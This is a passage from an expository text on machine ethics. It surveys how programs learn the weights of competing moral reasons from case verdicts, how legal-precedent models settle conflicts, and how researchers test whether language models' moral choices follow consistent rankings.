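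This rule can contradict itself in a new case. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is preferable under the first condition, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third. Truth-Teller's published rule had the same flaw. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every interaction between duties, and they expect further cases to refine the rule. Adding the pedestrian case would force the program to tighten the first condition, but a person would first have to think of that case.

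*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that cares for elderly people. The robot scores its possible actions on seven duties and sorts them with a learned rule. If the rule contradicts itself by ranking each of two actions above the other, the outcome may depend on which one the sorting procedure processes first.

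Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases that the program had learned from, and one of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The test shows that the training verdicts weren't peculiar to one person, but only about 11 of its questions were new cases that could test the learned rules.

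### A genetic algorithm for the weights

GenEth can't learn from inconsistent verdicts until someone removes the inconsistencies. Alcaraz and colleagues use a method that tolerates them. Experts supply the graph of reasons and of the undercutters, attenuators and amplifiers that affect them, and a genetic algorithm looks for the default weights. Such an algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection:

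1. **Start.** Create 10 candidates, each a complete list of default weights. Every weight can range from 0 to 5 and begins at 2.5.
2. **Evaluate.** Count the training cases in which each candidate gives the right verdict.
3. **Select.** Favour the candidates with the highest scores and keep some of them unchanged.
4. **Combine.** Replace 40 per cent of the candidates with new ones. Each new candidate takes the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from another.
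5. **Mutate.** Replace one randomly chosen weight in a candidate with a random number from 0 to 5.

The program repeats the last four steps until a candidate gets every training case right or 100 rounds have passed. Since all the candidates start identical, combining them produces nothing new until mutation has made them different.

The experiments used artificial cases that no person had judged. Alcaraz and colleagues generated a large random graph with known weights, drew 500 smaller cases from it, and calculated which of the five options in each case were permissible. They then hid the weights, trained the program on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. The program got about 90 per cent of the test cases right when the graph had 50 considerations (reasons and the facts that modify them), and more than 80 per cent when it had 100.

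They also ran a test without any learning, setting every weight to 2.5. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each of their four functions for calculating final weights.

| Function | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 62.0 | 28.3 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 69.1 | 23.0 |
| First mixed | 94.7 | 72.6 | 22.1 |
| Second mixed | 94.6 | 72.5 | 22.1 |

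Alcaraz and colleagues write that good weights account for around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but their results show 22 to 28. They probably measured the distance from equal weights to a perfect score, which is 27 to 38 points, but the learned weights fall a few points short of a perfect score.

The corrected figure strengthens the paper's conclusion that the graph's structure matters more than one might expect. It also means that most of the program's success depends on that structure, which experts would have to supply because the algorithm doesn't learn it.

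The case of the cake and the hungry niece shows how a program can do so well with equal weights. If every weight is 2.5, eating the cake wins by 5 to 2.5 at first. Once your mother has released you from your promise and your niece is sorry for stealing the toy, giving the cake away wins by 5 to 2.5 under the additive function. If only one of the two changes happens, the options tie. The original, unequal weights gave the same four verdicts. The program only has to identify which reasons have been cancelled and count the rest on each side.

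The weights may matter more in real dilemmas than in random cases, which often have many more reasons on one side than the other. People tend to argue about cases in which a few strong reasons oppose each other.

Another experiment added errors to the training cases. Each case had a chance of up to 40 per cent of being paired with a random set of permissible options instead of the correct one. Even at 40 per cent, average accuracy on the test cases stayed above 90 per cent. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the method is fit for real-world data, but random errors are the easiest kind to cope with because they don't all push the weights in the same direction. If all the experts undervalue the interests of children, the program will learn to undervalue them too.

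### Statistical models of people's choices

People don't always choose consistently, and different people weigh the same considerations differently. Economists and transport researchers have long used choice models to deal with both problems. Like other additive methods, these models give each option a total, but they use the totals to predict the probability of each choice.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, applied this approach to 99 Dutch car commuters, who each voted for or against 16 transport plans. Every plan would raise or lower four things: car tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year. In the most common version of the model, the logit model, the probability of supporting a plan is

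e^(total for the plan) ÷ (e^(total for the plan) + e^(total for opposing it))

where e is about 2.718. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent. The researcher then looks for the weights that make the commuters' actual votes most probable.

A latent class model estimates a separate set of weights for each of several groups of people, along with the size of each group. Nobody assigns people to groups beforehand. Martinho and colleagues chose three groups because a larger number would have been hard to interpret, although the usual statistical criterion favoured four or more.

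| | Group 1 (14%) | Group 2 (65%) | Group 3 (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower car tax | 2.56 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Less commuting time | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.72 |
| Fewer serious injuries | 0.21 | 1.92 | 0.75 |
| Fewer deaths | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Total for opposing any plan | −0.52 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

A plan's total is the sum of the weights of everything it improves, minus the weights of everything it makes worse. For example, one plan lowers tax and commuting time but causes more injuries and deaths. For the largest group, its total is 0.97 + 0.33 − 1.92 − 1.41 = −2.03, against 1.52 for opposing it, so the predicted support is 3 per cent. Predicted support is 92 per cent in the first group, which cares mostly about tax, and 60 per cent in the third, which cares mostly about time.

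Martinho and colleagues imagined an AI system that chooses plans for the whole society by averaging the groups' totals, with each group counted according to its size. They compared it with a system that uses one set of weights for everyone. Both systems ranked the original 16 plans in the same order, but they disagreed about which plan was better in 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of new plans.

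They see the three groups as a way to build moral uncertainty into an AI system, and think such a system's decisions should generally be preferred. However, an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so once the groups' weights are averaged, the system ranks plans by a single set of weights, as its rival does. The result no longer shows where the groups disagree. To preserve that information, the system would have to keep the three totals separate and flag plans the groups disagree on.

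Later studies have used similar methods on other questions. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) grouped people by the ethical principles they want AI systems to follow and found that a model with four groups fitted best. Two more papers extend the work to language models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices follow one fixed ranking, and *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compares language models' summed scores with 250 human choices.

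Other researchers question whether people have stable weights. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patient should receive a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

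Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose we train an additive model on such a person's choices between patients with no dependents and patients with two. The model can predict every choice correctly by giving each dependent a positive weight. But it will then wrongly predict that the person would favour a patient with four dependents over a similar patient with one.

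In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem with a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature, such as reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then combines the simplified features into a choice. It predicted choices about kidneys at least as accurately as earlier models. That is encouraging, but if a model that simplifies features and one that only weights them are equally accurate, their accuracy doesn't show which one describes how people think.

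### Many weightings fit the same verdicts

All these methods have the same limitation, which we can measure in MedEthEx's 18 cases. Suppose again that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8. Weights of 2 for harm, 2 for quality of life and 3 for autonomy then fit the four training cases, but so do weights of 4, 2 and 3, so nobody can tell from those cases whether preventing harm counts for more than improving quality of life. Anderson and colleagues present the learned rule as support for Ross's view that it does, but this part of the rule goes beyond the training cases. They note that other rules would also cover the cases, and that their program is biased toward rules with few conditions.

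Another case settles this question. Suppose a misinformed patient's refusal would cause some harm but no loss in quality of life. With weights of 2, 2 and 3, the health worker should accept the refusal, because autonomy outweighs harm by 6 to 4. With weights of 4, 2 and 3, the worker should try again, because harm outweighs autonomy by 8 to 6. In the complete set of 18 verdicts, the verdict for this case is to try again, so harm does count for more.

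Even so, the 18 verdicts don't determine how much more. Both of these weightings get all of them right:

| | Weighting A | Weighting B |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 11 | 11 |
| Improving quality of life | 9 | 4 |
| Respecting autonomy | 10 | 7 |

Suppose a patient can have only one of two treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor. One is 2 points better at preventing harm, and the other is 4 points better for quality of life. Under weighting A, the second treatment comes out ahead by 36 to 22, and under weighting B, the first does by 22 to 16. MedEthEx's learned rule makes each treatment preferable to the other. Harm can weigh anything from just over 1 to just under 3.5 times as much as quality of life without changing any of the 18 verdicts.

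A perfect record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that a program has the right strengths. In the genetic algorithm experiments, too, the program using the additive function was right about 95 per cent of the time on cases that Alcaraz and colleagues had generated with the other functions, which was better than it did on cases generated with the additive function. It predicted those verdicts well even though it had the wrong account of how modifiers change a reason's weight. Alcaraz and colleagues measured how often the program's verdicts were right, but did not report how close the learned weights were to the hidden ones.

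If new cases closely resemble the old ones, a defender of these methods can reasonably reply that a program only needs the right verdicts. That reply fails for the two treatments. It also fails if the program has to explain its decision, because weightings A and B differ greatly in how much importance they assign to a patient's quality of life.

More cases help only if they are well chosen. A hundred easy cases may leave the range of weights unchanged, while one case on which the remaining weightings disagree can narrow it sharply. The programmer can look for cases that produce such disagreement and ask the judges to decide them. As a precaution, the program can also keep every weighting that fits, as with the several weightings for Sartre's student, and give a verdict only when they all agree. Models of legal precedent use decided cases in a related way, as constraints on later decisions.

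### Whose verdicts should count?

MedEthEx learned from the project's own ethicist and from the views of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Martinho and colleagues used ordinary commuters. The choice of whom to learn from matters because experts and the public sometimes disagree. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, gives the example of self-driving cars, which a German commission said must not use people's ages to decide whom to save. In surveys, the public is usually willing to spare the young over the old. A program trained on the public's verdicts would therefore learn to give weight to age, which the commission forbids.

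Anderson and Anderson use only cases on which ethicists agree. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Awad and colleagues also suggest that starting from consensus may be useful.

Learning strengths from agreed cases is difficult because agreement is most common in easy cases, which provide the least information about strengths. Almost any sensible weighting implies that a doctor shouldn't pester a well-informed patient about a trivial treatment. A case in which the reasons are nearly balanced would narrow the range of weights much more, but ethicists are also most likely to disagree about it. Consensus may also be rarer than expected. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because bioethicists agree more than other applied ethicists,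 yet in the test of GenEth, the dilemma about refused treatment produced the most disagreement.

A program can still learn from consensus cases alone if it gives a verdict only when every weighting that fits those cases leads to the same one, because it then doesn't need to know the exact strengths. It would have to leave the choice between the two treatments to a person, as Anderson and Anderson recommend for disputed cases.

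Awad and colleagues also discuss using the public's verdicts after correcting for ignorance and bias. For kidney allocation, researchers would first ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, then estimate the weights of those features from choices between pairs of patients. They would adjust the weights using further experiments on what unbiased people would choose. Most people don't know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, for instance, and might judge differently if they did. Telling people about dialysis is uncontroversial, but deciding which of their judgments are biased is itself a moral decision. People who think favouring the young is a prejudice would remove that preference from the data, while others would keep it because they think the young have more to lose.

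## How do decided cases settle which reasons take priority?

MedEthEx and similar programs generalise from people's verdicts to every new case. Judges in common-law countries such as England use earlier decisions more cautiously. They must respect precedents, the earlier decisions that bear on a case, but may decide what the precedents leave open. Researchers in AI and law have tried to define exactly what respecting a precedent involves, and some now want to use the same method for moral conflicts.

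### Arguing from shared and unshared factors

Kevin Ashley modelled legal argument in a program called HYPO before he worked on Truth-Teller. A later program, CATO, taught law students to argue from cases. Both dealt with lawsuits over trade secrets and described each case by its factors, which are recurring features that favour one side. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, use four of CATO's factors:

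| Factor | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff took measures to keep the secret | Plaintiff |
| The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Competitors could reverse-engineer the product | Defendant |
| The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant |

Suppose a plaintiff who took security measures once won a case, even though the plaintiff had disclosed information and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. In a new case, the plaintiff also took security measures and competitors could also reverse-engineer the product, but the plaintiff disclosed nothing and the defendant used deception.

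An argument in this style has up to three steps. The plaintiff cites the earlier case and points to the factors it shares with the new one. The defendant can then distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference, or cite another case that went the other way. Finally, the plaintiff tries to rebut this reply. Here the defendant has no useful difference to point to, because both differences make the new plaintiff's case stronger.

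Arguments like these show a lawyer what can be said for each side. They don't establish when a court has no choice.

### The reason model and the result model

Horty and Bench-Capon developed the reason model to answer that question. The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto sets it out in a paper that Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) published in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. A decided case has three parts:

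- **Facts:** a set of factors, each favouring one of the two sides.
- **Outcome:** the side that won.
- **Reason:** one or more of the winning side's factors, which the court gives as its ground.

A decision gives the court's reason priority over every set of opposing factors present in the case. More precisely, suppose the facts are X and the reason is U. A set V of factors for the winning side ranks above a set W for the losing side if V contains all of U and X contains all of W. The model allows a new decision only if adding it to the case base does not leave any two sets each ranked above the other.

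The ranking compares sets of reasons, so it can record that one reason is stronger than two others together. A ranking of single reasons would not determine whether this is true.

The result model works the same way, except that the reason always consists of all the winning side's factors. A precedent then binds a court only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side, meaning that the new case contains every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor that favours the loser.

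### Victor's case as a precedent

Suppose an ethics committee considers a simplified version of Victor's case. Two reasons favor telling the client about his inexperience: her right to know and the possible harm to her. One reason, the money, favors silence. The committee decides that Victor should tell her because she has a right to know. This decision gives her right to know priority over the money, whether or not there are other reasons for telling.

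Three other professionals now have to decide whether to tell a client about their inexperience:

| Professional | Reasons for telling | Reasons for silence | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, an architect | Right to know, possible harm, goodwill | Money | Must tell | Must tell |
| Bruno, an accountant | Right to know | Money | Must tell | Open |
| Dina, a surveyor | Right to know, possible harm | Money, a bystander's serious distress | Open | Open |

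If the committee's stated reason counts, letting Bruno stay silent would contradict its decision about Victor, because the committee would have to rank money above the right to know. Under the result model, only the facts and the outcome count, so the committee has only ranked the right to know and the possible harm together above money. Bruno's client faces no such harm, so the committee is free to decide either way.

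Dina's business partner normally does this kind of work but is recovering from a breakdown. Telling the client would expose this and cause the partner serious distress. Under the reason model, the committee can decide either way, but it can't give any reason it likes:

| Decision | What it would rank | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell, because of the right to know | Right to know above money and distress together | Yes |
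| Stay silent, because of the money | Money above right to know | No |
| Stay silent, because of the distress | Distress above right to know and possible harm together | Yes |
| Stay silent, because of the money and the distress | Money and distress together above right to know and possible harm together | Yes |

If the committee chooses silence, it distinguishes Dina's case from Victor's by pointing to the distress. It changes the rule "tell clients if they have a right to know" to "tell clients if they have a right to know, unless telling would seriously distress somebody else". Joseph Raz held that a court may change an earlier rule only by narrowing it, and only if the narrower rule still gives the right result in the earlier case. This change meets both conditions because it only adds an exception, and Victor must still tell.

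Which later cases the decision settles depends on the reason the committee relied on. Suppose a fourth professional has no money at stake, but telling would distress a colleague. If the committee relied on distress alone in Dina's case, this professional must stay silent too, but if it relied on money and distress together, its decision doesn't settle the fourth case.

### From courts to machines

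In 2022, Canavotto and Horty proposed using this method in machine ethics as a compromise between handwritten rules and machine learning. Programmers who write moral rules by hand have to foresee every circumstance that might matter. Machine learning avoids this, but it may be unclear what the system has learned. Under the proposal, people supply verdicts on cases, and the program stores them as rankings that anyone can inspect.

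*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes the resulting body of norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. It grows one decision at a time, and the decision-makers don't have to agree on a complete set of rules first. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports that Canavotto is developing the approach with Horty and Eric Pacuit, and that one possible application is a robot childminder. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a related project to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain.

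A childminder is a sensible test because parents make many small decisions and rarely write down their rules. But the program can use those decisions as precedents only if it can recognise when two cases involve the same reason.

### What intermediate factors add

In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty imagine two parents, Jack and Jo, whose children sometimes ask for ice cream. One child, Emma, folded her clothes at home but threw her toys on the floor. At school, she handed in her homework but was inattentive. Jo concludes that Emma behaved at home but misbehaved at school, and that behaving at home matters more, so she lets Emma have ice cream. Then another child, Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

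If a program stores only the basic facts, Jo's decision ranks folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive. None of this applies to Max, so Jack can refuse. "Behaved at home" and "misbehaved at school" are intermediate factors, conclusions that come between the basic facts and the verdict. If the program also stores these, Max's case has the same structure as Emma's, and Jack has to say yes.

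Intermediate factors can also give a parent more freedom to decide. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive, and Jo concluded that she had behaved both at home and at school. Max then folds his clothes and is inattentive, but hands in no homework. If only the basic facts are considered, Jo has ranked folding clothes above being inattentive, so Jack must agree to the ice cream. With intermediate factors, Jack may refuse, because Max misbehaved at school and Emma did not, so Jo never had to rank good behaviour at home above bad behaviour at school.

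Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors are not part of the law. The people who build a program invent them to describe how judges reason, and judges might not recognise them. CATO originally used them to group basic factors that could substitute for each other or cancel each other out. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade secrets, but they are interested in moral and social reasoning more generally. Jack and Jo, for example, do think in terms of behaving at home and at school.

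That reply works when the decision-makers choose the intermediate factors themselves. Otherwise, the programmer's categories can settle cases that nobody has judged. If a program groups money and professional standing under "self-interest", the decision about Victor also ranks the client's right to know above professional standing. Without this category, the committee has not yet decided that question. One of the ethicists who evaluated Truth-Teller objected to a very similar grouping.

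### When precedents contradict each other

The reason model assumes a consistent case base. Suppose a second committee considers a case in which the right to know favours telling, while money and professional standing favour silence. It chooses silence because of the money. The case base now ranks the right to know above money and money above the right to know. Under the original rule, the model allows no further decisions, because the contradiction remains whatever anyone decides.

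Canavotto's paper in the volume by Maranhão and colleagues develops a suggestion by Horty that a new decision should merely add no new contradictions. Take a case with right to know and possible harm on one side, and money and professional standing on the other:

| Decision | Does it add a contradiction? |
|---|---|
| Tell, because of the right to know | Yes, with the second committee's decision |
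| Tell, because of the right to know and the possible harm | No |
| Stay silent, because of the money | Yes, with the decision about Victor |
| Stay silent, because of the money and professional standing | No |

For example, staying silent because of the money would rank money above the right to know and possible harm together. The decision about Victor ranks those two above money, and no earlier decision had ranked money above them. The committee can still choose either outcome, but only for a fuller reason than the one given in either precedent.

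Canavotto also derives a simpler test for outcomes. A precedent covers a new case if the precedent's reason is present again and the new case contains no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. If precedents for only one outcome, telling or silence, cover the case, the committee must choose that outcome. If precedents for both outcomes cover it, or none do, the committee may choose either. The committee therefore never has conflicting obligations, even if the case base is inconsistent.

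However, the test ignores how many precedents support each side. If ninety-nine decisions for telling and one careless decision for silence all cover a case, the committee is free to choose silence. A program should at least report that it found precedents on both sides, because this is very different from finding none.

Courts have other ways to resolve such conflicts. Suppose the court in the second trade-secrets case found for the defendant despite the deception, and a third case has all four factors. Even under the stricter result model, the first case requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant. Di Florio and colleagues resolve this conflict with a common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail.

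Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, first remove precedents that no longer bind the court:

1. Keep only relevant earlier decisions by courts with authority over this one.
2. Remove decisions that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
3. Remove decisions that a court made in ignorance of a binding precedent.

If the remaining precedents still conflict, the rank of the courts and the dates of the decisions may resolve the conflict. The paper also shows when rank and date give an unambiguous answer. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) combines rank and time with a hierarchy of factors.

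Ranking decisions by their date and by the authority of whoever made them suits courts better than ethics. A hospital can give one committee authority over another, which may be a good way to reach a decision, but neither a committee's rank nor the date of its decision makes its moral judgement correct.

In ordinary moral reasoning, people can also change the earlier judgement. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, discusses an example from Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. A family in occupied Norway was sheltering Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis. The mother reluctantly concluded that they should hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what another family should do if he were in Jan's position. She could not accept that the other family should hand Marius over, found no relevant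 difference between the cases and changed her mind about Jan.

As Paulo explains, she could instead have looked for a relevant difference and tested it against further cases. The reason model allows this response, called distinguishing, but does not allow a past verdict to be changed. Overruling partly solves this problem, because without it a program would have to keep following a bad decision about Victor in every case the decision covers.

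### An agent that learns by correction

A program can also get its precedents from corrections to its own behaviour. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that starts with no moral rules and has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. If the agent bumps into people on the bridge, it may push them into the water. People can also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the agent rescues them.

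The agent represents reasons by Horty's default rules, with a priority order between them. At each step, it does the following:

1. **Look for reasons.** It notes the morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. **Apply the rules.** It works out which obligations follow from the rules it has learned, and whether any action would satisfy all of them.
3. **Choose.** If the priority order leaves several acceptable sets of rules, it picks one at random, so that it doesn't stand still.
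4. **Act.** If it has to achieve a moral goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. If it only has to avoid something, such as pushing people, a filter blocks the unsafe actions and it carries on with the delivery.
5. **Learn.** A "moral judge" may name an obligation that the agent violated and the fact behind it. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above every rule it had just followed.

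Suppose the agent has learned to rescue people and not to push them, but neither rule has priority yet. Somebody is drowning, and the agent would have to push another person off the bridge to reach them by the quickest route. The agent happens to follow the rule against pushing and continues its delivery by another route. The judge objects that it should have gone to the rescue. From then on, the rescue rule takes priority whenever the two conflict.

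Dargasz considers this priority arguably sound, but many people would say that the agent may not endanger one person to save another. The agent cannot question the judge, which in the experiments was a set of rules, not a person. The agent learned its reasons and priorities from the judge's feedback and acted on them, which shows that the mechanism works in a small world with a consistent judge.

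This learning rule draws broader conclusions from a case than the reason model does. If separate corrections rank the right to know above money and above professional standing, the agent will rank it above the two combined, whereas the reason model leaves that question open. The agent also infers, without asking the judge, that if one reason outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third.

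An inconsistent judge would cause a more serious problem. If the judge ranks rescuing above not pushing and reverses that ranking in a later case, the published algorithm adds the second priority without deleting the first. In the next conflict, each rule defeats the other, so the only acceptable set of rules is the empty one. The agent then follows neither rule and continues its delivery. If the judge objects again, nothing changes, because a correction only ranks a rule above the rules the agent has just followed, and this time there were none. Letting a later correction replace an earlier one, as when a court overrules itself, would prevent this.

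### How much do precedents settle?

A program that uses the reason model can justify its verdicts without numbers. It can explain why Bruno should tell his client by citing the decision about Victor and the committee's reason. This is more informative than a total score, and anyone who disagrees knows which decision to challenge. But the explanation shows only that the verdict follows from an earlier one, so the explanation is no better than that earlier verdict.

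The order of the cases also affects what the committee decides. Suppose that, without any precedents, the committee would have let Bruno stay silent because of the money. If it considers Victor's case first, Bruno has to tell. If it considers Bruno's case first, he may stay silent, and the committee can still require Victor to tell because of the right to know and the possible harm together.

The reason model also checks only for direct contradictions. Suppose three decisions rank the right to know above money, money above a buyer's need for information, and the buyer's need for information above professional standing. In a fourth case, the committee can still rank professional standing above the right to know, which makes the rankings circular, because no earlier decision compared those two. Chaining the rankings, as Dargasz's agent does, would prevent this, but it assumes that each reason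 has the same strength in every case.

Each factor also has a fixed side, so a fact that can count either way needs two entries, as in the graph of reasons. Simple factors don't come in degrees either. In an example from Canavotto's paper, two students ask for homework extensions. Ann will be at a conference all week and gets an extension, while Bob will be at a conference for two days and doesn't. If the program records only that each student is at a conference, Bob can complain that the decisions are inconsistent, but if it records how many days each of them will miss, his case is weaker than Ann's and the teacher may refuse. Some later versions of the model allow factors with several values. *From Cases to Decisions through ASP* (Chroust, 2025) examines the strengths and weaknesses of one of these, Horty's dimensional reason model.

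The biggest practical limitation is that each decision settles few cases. Adding a bystander's distress to Victor's original six reasons makes four reasons for telling and three for silence, which gives 105 combinations with at least one reason on each side. Under the reason model, the simplified decision about Victor settles 8 of them. If the committee lets Dina stay silent because of the distress, its decision settles another 12, leaving 85 open. Under the result model, the same two decisions settle only 10.

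Some decisions settle more combinations than others. If professional standing had also counted against telling in Victor's case, and the committee had given the same reason, its decision would have settled 24 combinations instead of 8. A programmer can therefore make better use of a committee's time by choosing cases in which one reason may prevail over many.

When the decided cases don't settle a new one, the program can ask a person and store the answer as a new precedent. Dargasz's agent instead chooses at random and waits for a correction, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when a real person is drowning.

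## How do language models weigh competing reasons?

Researchers have to infer from a language model's answers how strongly it weighs a reason, such as having made a promise. They can't look this up in the model, because developers don't enter any of its billions of numbers as the strength of a reason. Many different weightings can fit the same answers.

Tests in 2026 found that leading models' moral choices often fit a ranking of values, but that swapping the order of the two options can change the ranking. These tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones.

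### From choices to scores

The usual method treats values like chess players. The researcher collects many dilemmas in which one action serves, say, honesty and the other serves care. The model has to pick one, and the value behind its choice wins the match. The Bradley–Terry model then looks for strengths that best fit the results, using this formula:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

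Suppose a model faces 30 dilemmas for each pair among honesty, care and privacy. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these invented results exactly:

| Pair | Result | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against care | 20–10 | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| Care against privacy | 20–10 | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Honesty against privacy | 24–6 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same thing on another scale:

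probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Honesty has a rating of 1,620, care 1,500 and privacy 1,380, where the average rating is 1,500. This is an interval scale, so we can't add the ratings of care and privacy to find out whether together they outweigh honesty.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ranks 16 values using bootstrapped Elo ratings. Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players, change after every match, so the order of the matches affects them. Researchers often reduce this effect by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the ratings on many random samples of the matches.

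A high score for a value shows that a model often chooses it, but not necessarily that the model gives it great weight. If honesty narrowly outweighs care in every dilemma, the model will choose honesty every time, and the gap in scores will be very large. Honesty will also look strong if the dilemmas set serious lies against small kindnesses.

### Circles and contexts

A model's choices needn't fit any set of strengths. Suppose another model produces these results:

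| Pair | Actual choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against care | Honesty wins 27–3 (90%) | Honesty wins 67% |
| Care against privacy | Care wins 21–9 (70%) | Care wins 47% |
| Privacy against honesty | Privacy wins 18–12 (60%) | Privacy wins 37% |

These choices form a cycle in which honesty beats care, care beats privacy, and privacy beats honesty. The scores still rank honesty first (1,572), privacy second (1,476) and care third (1,452), because they depend only on each value's total wins (39, 27 and 24). Anyone who sees only the ranking will wrongly expect honesty to beat privacy and privacy to beat care. The researcher has to check the results for each pair to find the cycle.

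Scores can also hide the effect of context. Suppose a model always chooses honesty over care in 15 medical dilemmas and always chooses care over honesty in 15 family dilemmas. The two values then tie, and the model looks indecisive even though it was consistent within each setting. With 20 medical dilemmas and 10 family ones, honesty would score higher, so the ranking depends on the mix of cases the researcher chose.

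Forced choices also prevent a model from answering that neither reason is stronger. *CLASH*, a collection of 345 high-stakes dilemmas, is one attempt to study such ambivalence.

### Do the choices fit any ranking?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* reports a direct search for circles in the moral judgments of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, a model read one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs and chose which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty, which makes 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in total.

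In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. The model gave those answers a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Fitting a ranking is a demanding test, because answers chosen by coin toss for each of the 21 pairs would do so in only about one in 400 sets. The paper nevertheless presents the results as evidence of weak structure.

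The order in which the two wrongs were presented had a more worrying effect. Swapping them changed the ranking, or which answers were inconsistent with it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since two neighbours trading places counts as a change. But in one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

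A model that always picks the first option can make choices that fit a ranking perfectly. If the questions always show physical care before fairness and fairness before loyalty, the model will seem to rank them in that order, and its ranking will reverse when the researcher reverses the order. Choices that fit a ranking are therefore good evidence of weighing only if the ranking stays the same when the order is reversed.

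When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a ranking, with violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the rankings in the separate sets. The average still reflects a tendency, because physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that fitted a ranking. But human raters had also judged the physical violations more severe than the disloyal ones at every level, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than the kind of principle.

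All five models answered without reasoning first. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, also tested models that could reason before answering. In their view, a model that chooses A over B should still choose A if A is improved. They took 100 statements, created three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and asked models to compare all seven versions with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

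Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The largest GPT-5.4 model was not the most consistent of the three. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the stronger one about 97 per cent of the time, but they didn't reliably take the difference in strength into account in other comparisons.

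The measure is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole comparison, and a dip may not be a mistake if the options are incomparable. It is also too lenient, because a model that does not respond to the improvements passes by choosing all seven versions equally often. Opus 4.6 came unusually close to this pattern, so part of its high score may reflect insensitivity.

Training may produce more stable preferences than instructions do. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that small models lost their bias towards one position after training on dilemmas between honesty, justice and autonomy, while larger models given only instructions remained brittle.

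### Stated priorities and actual choices

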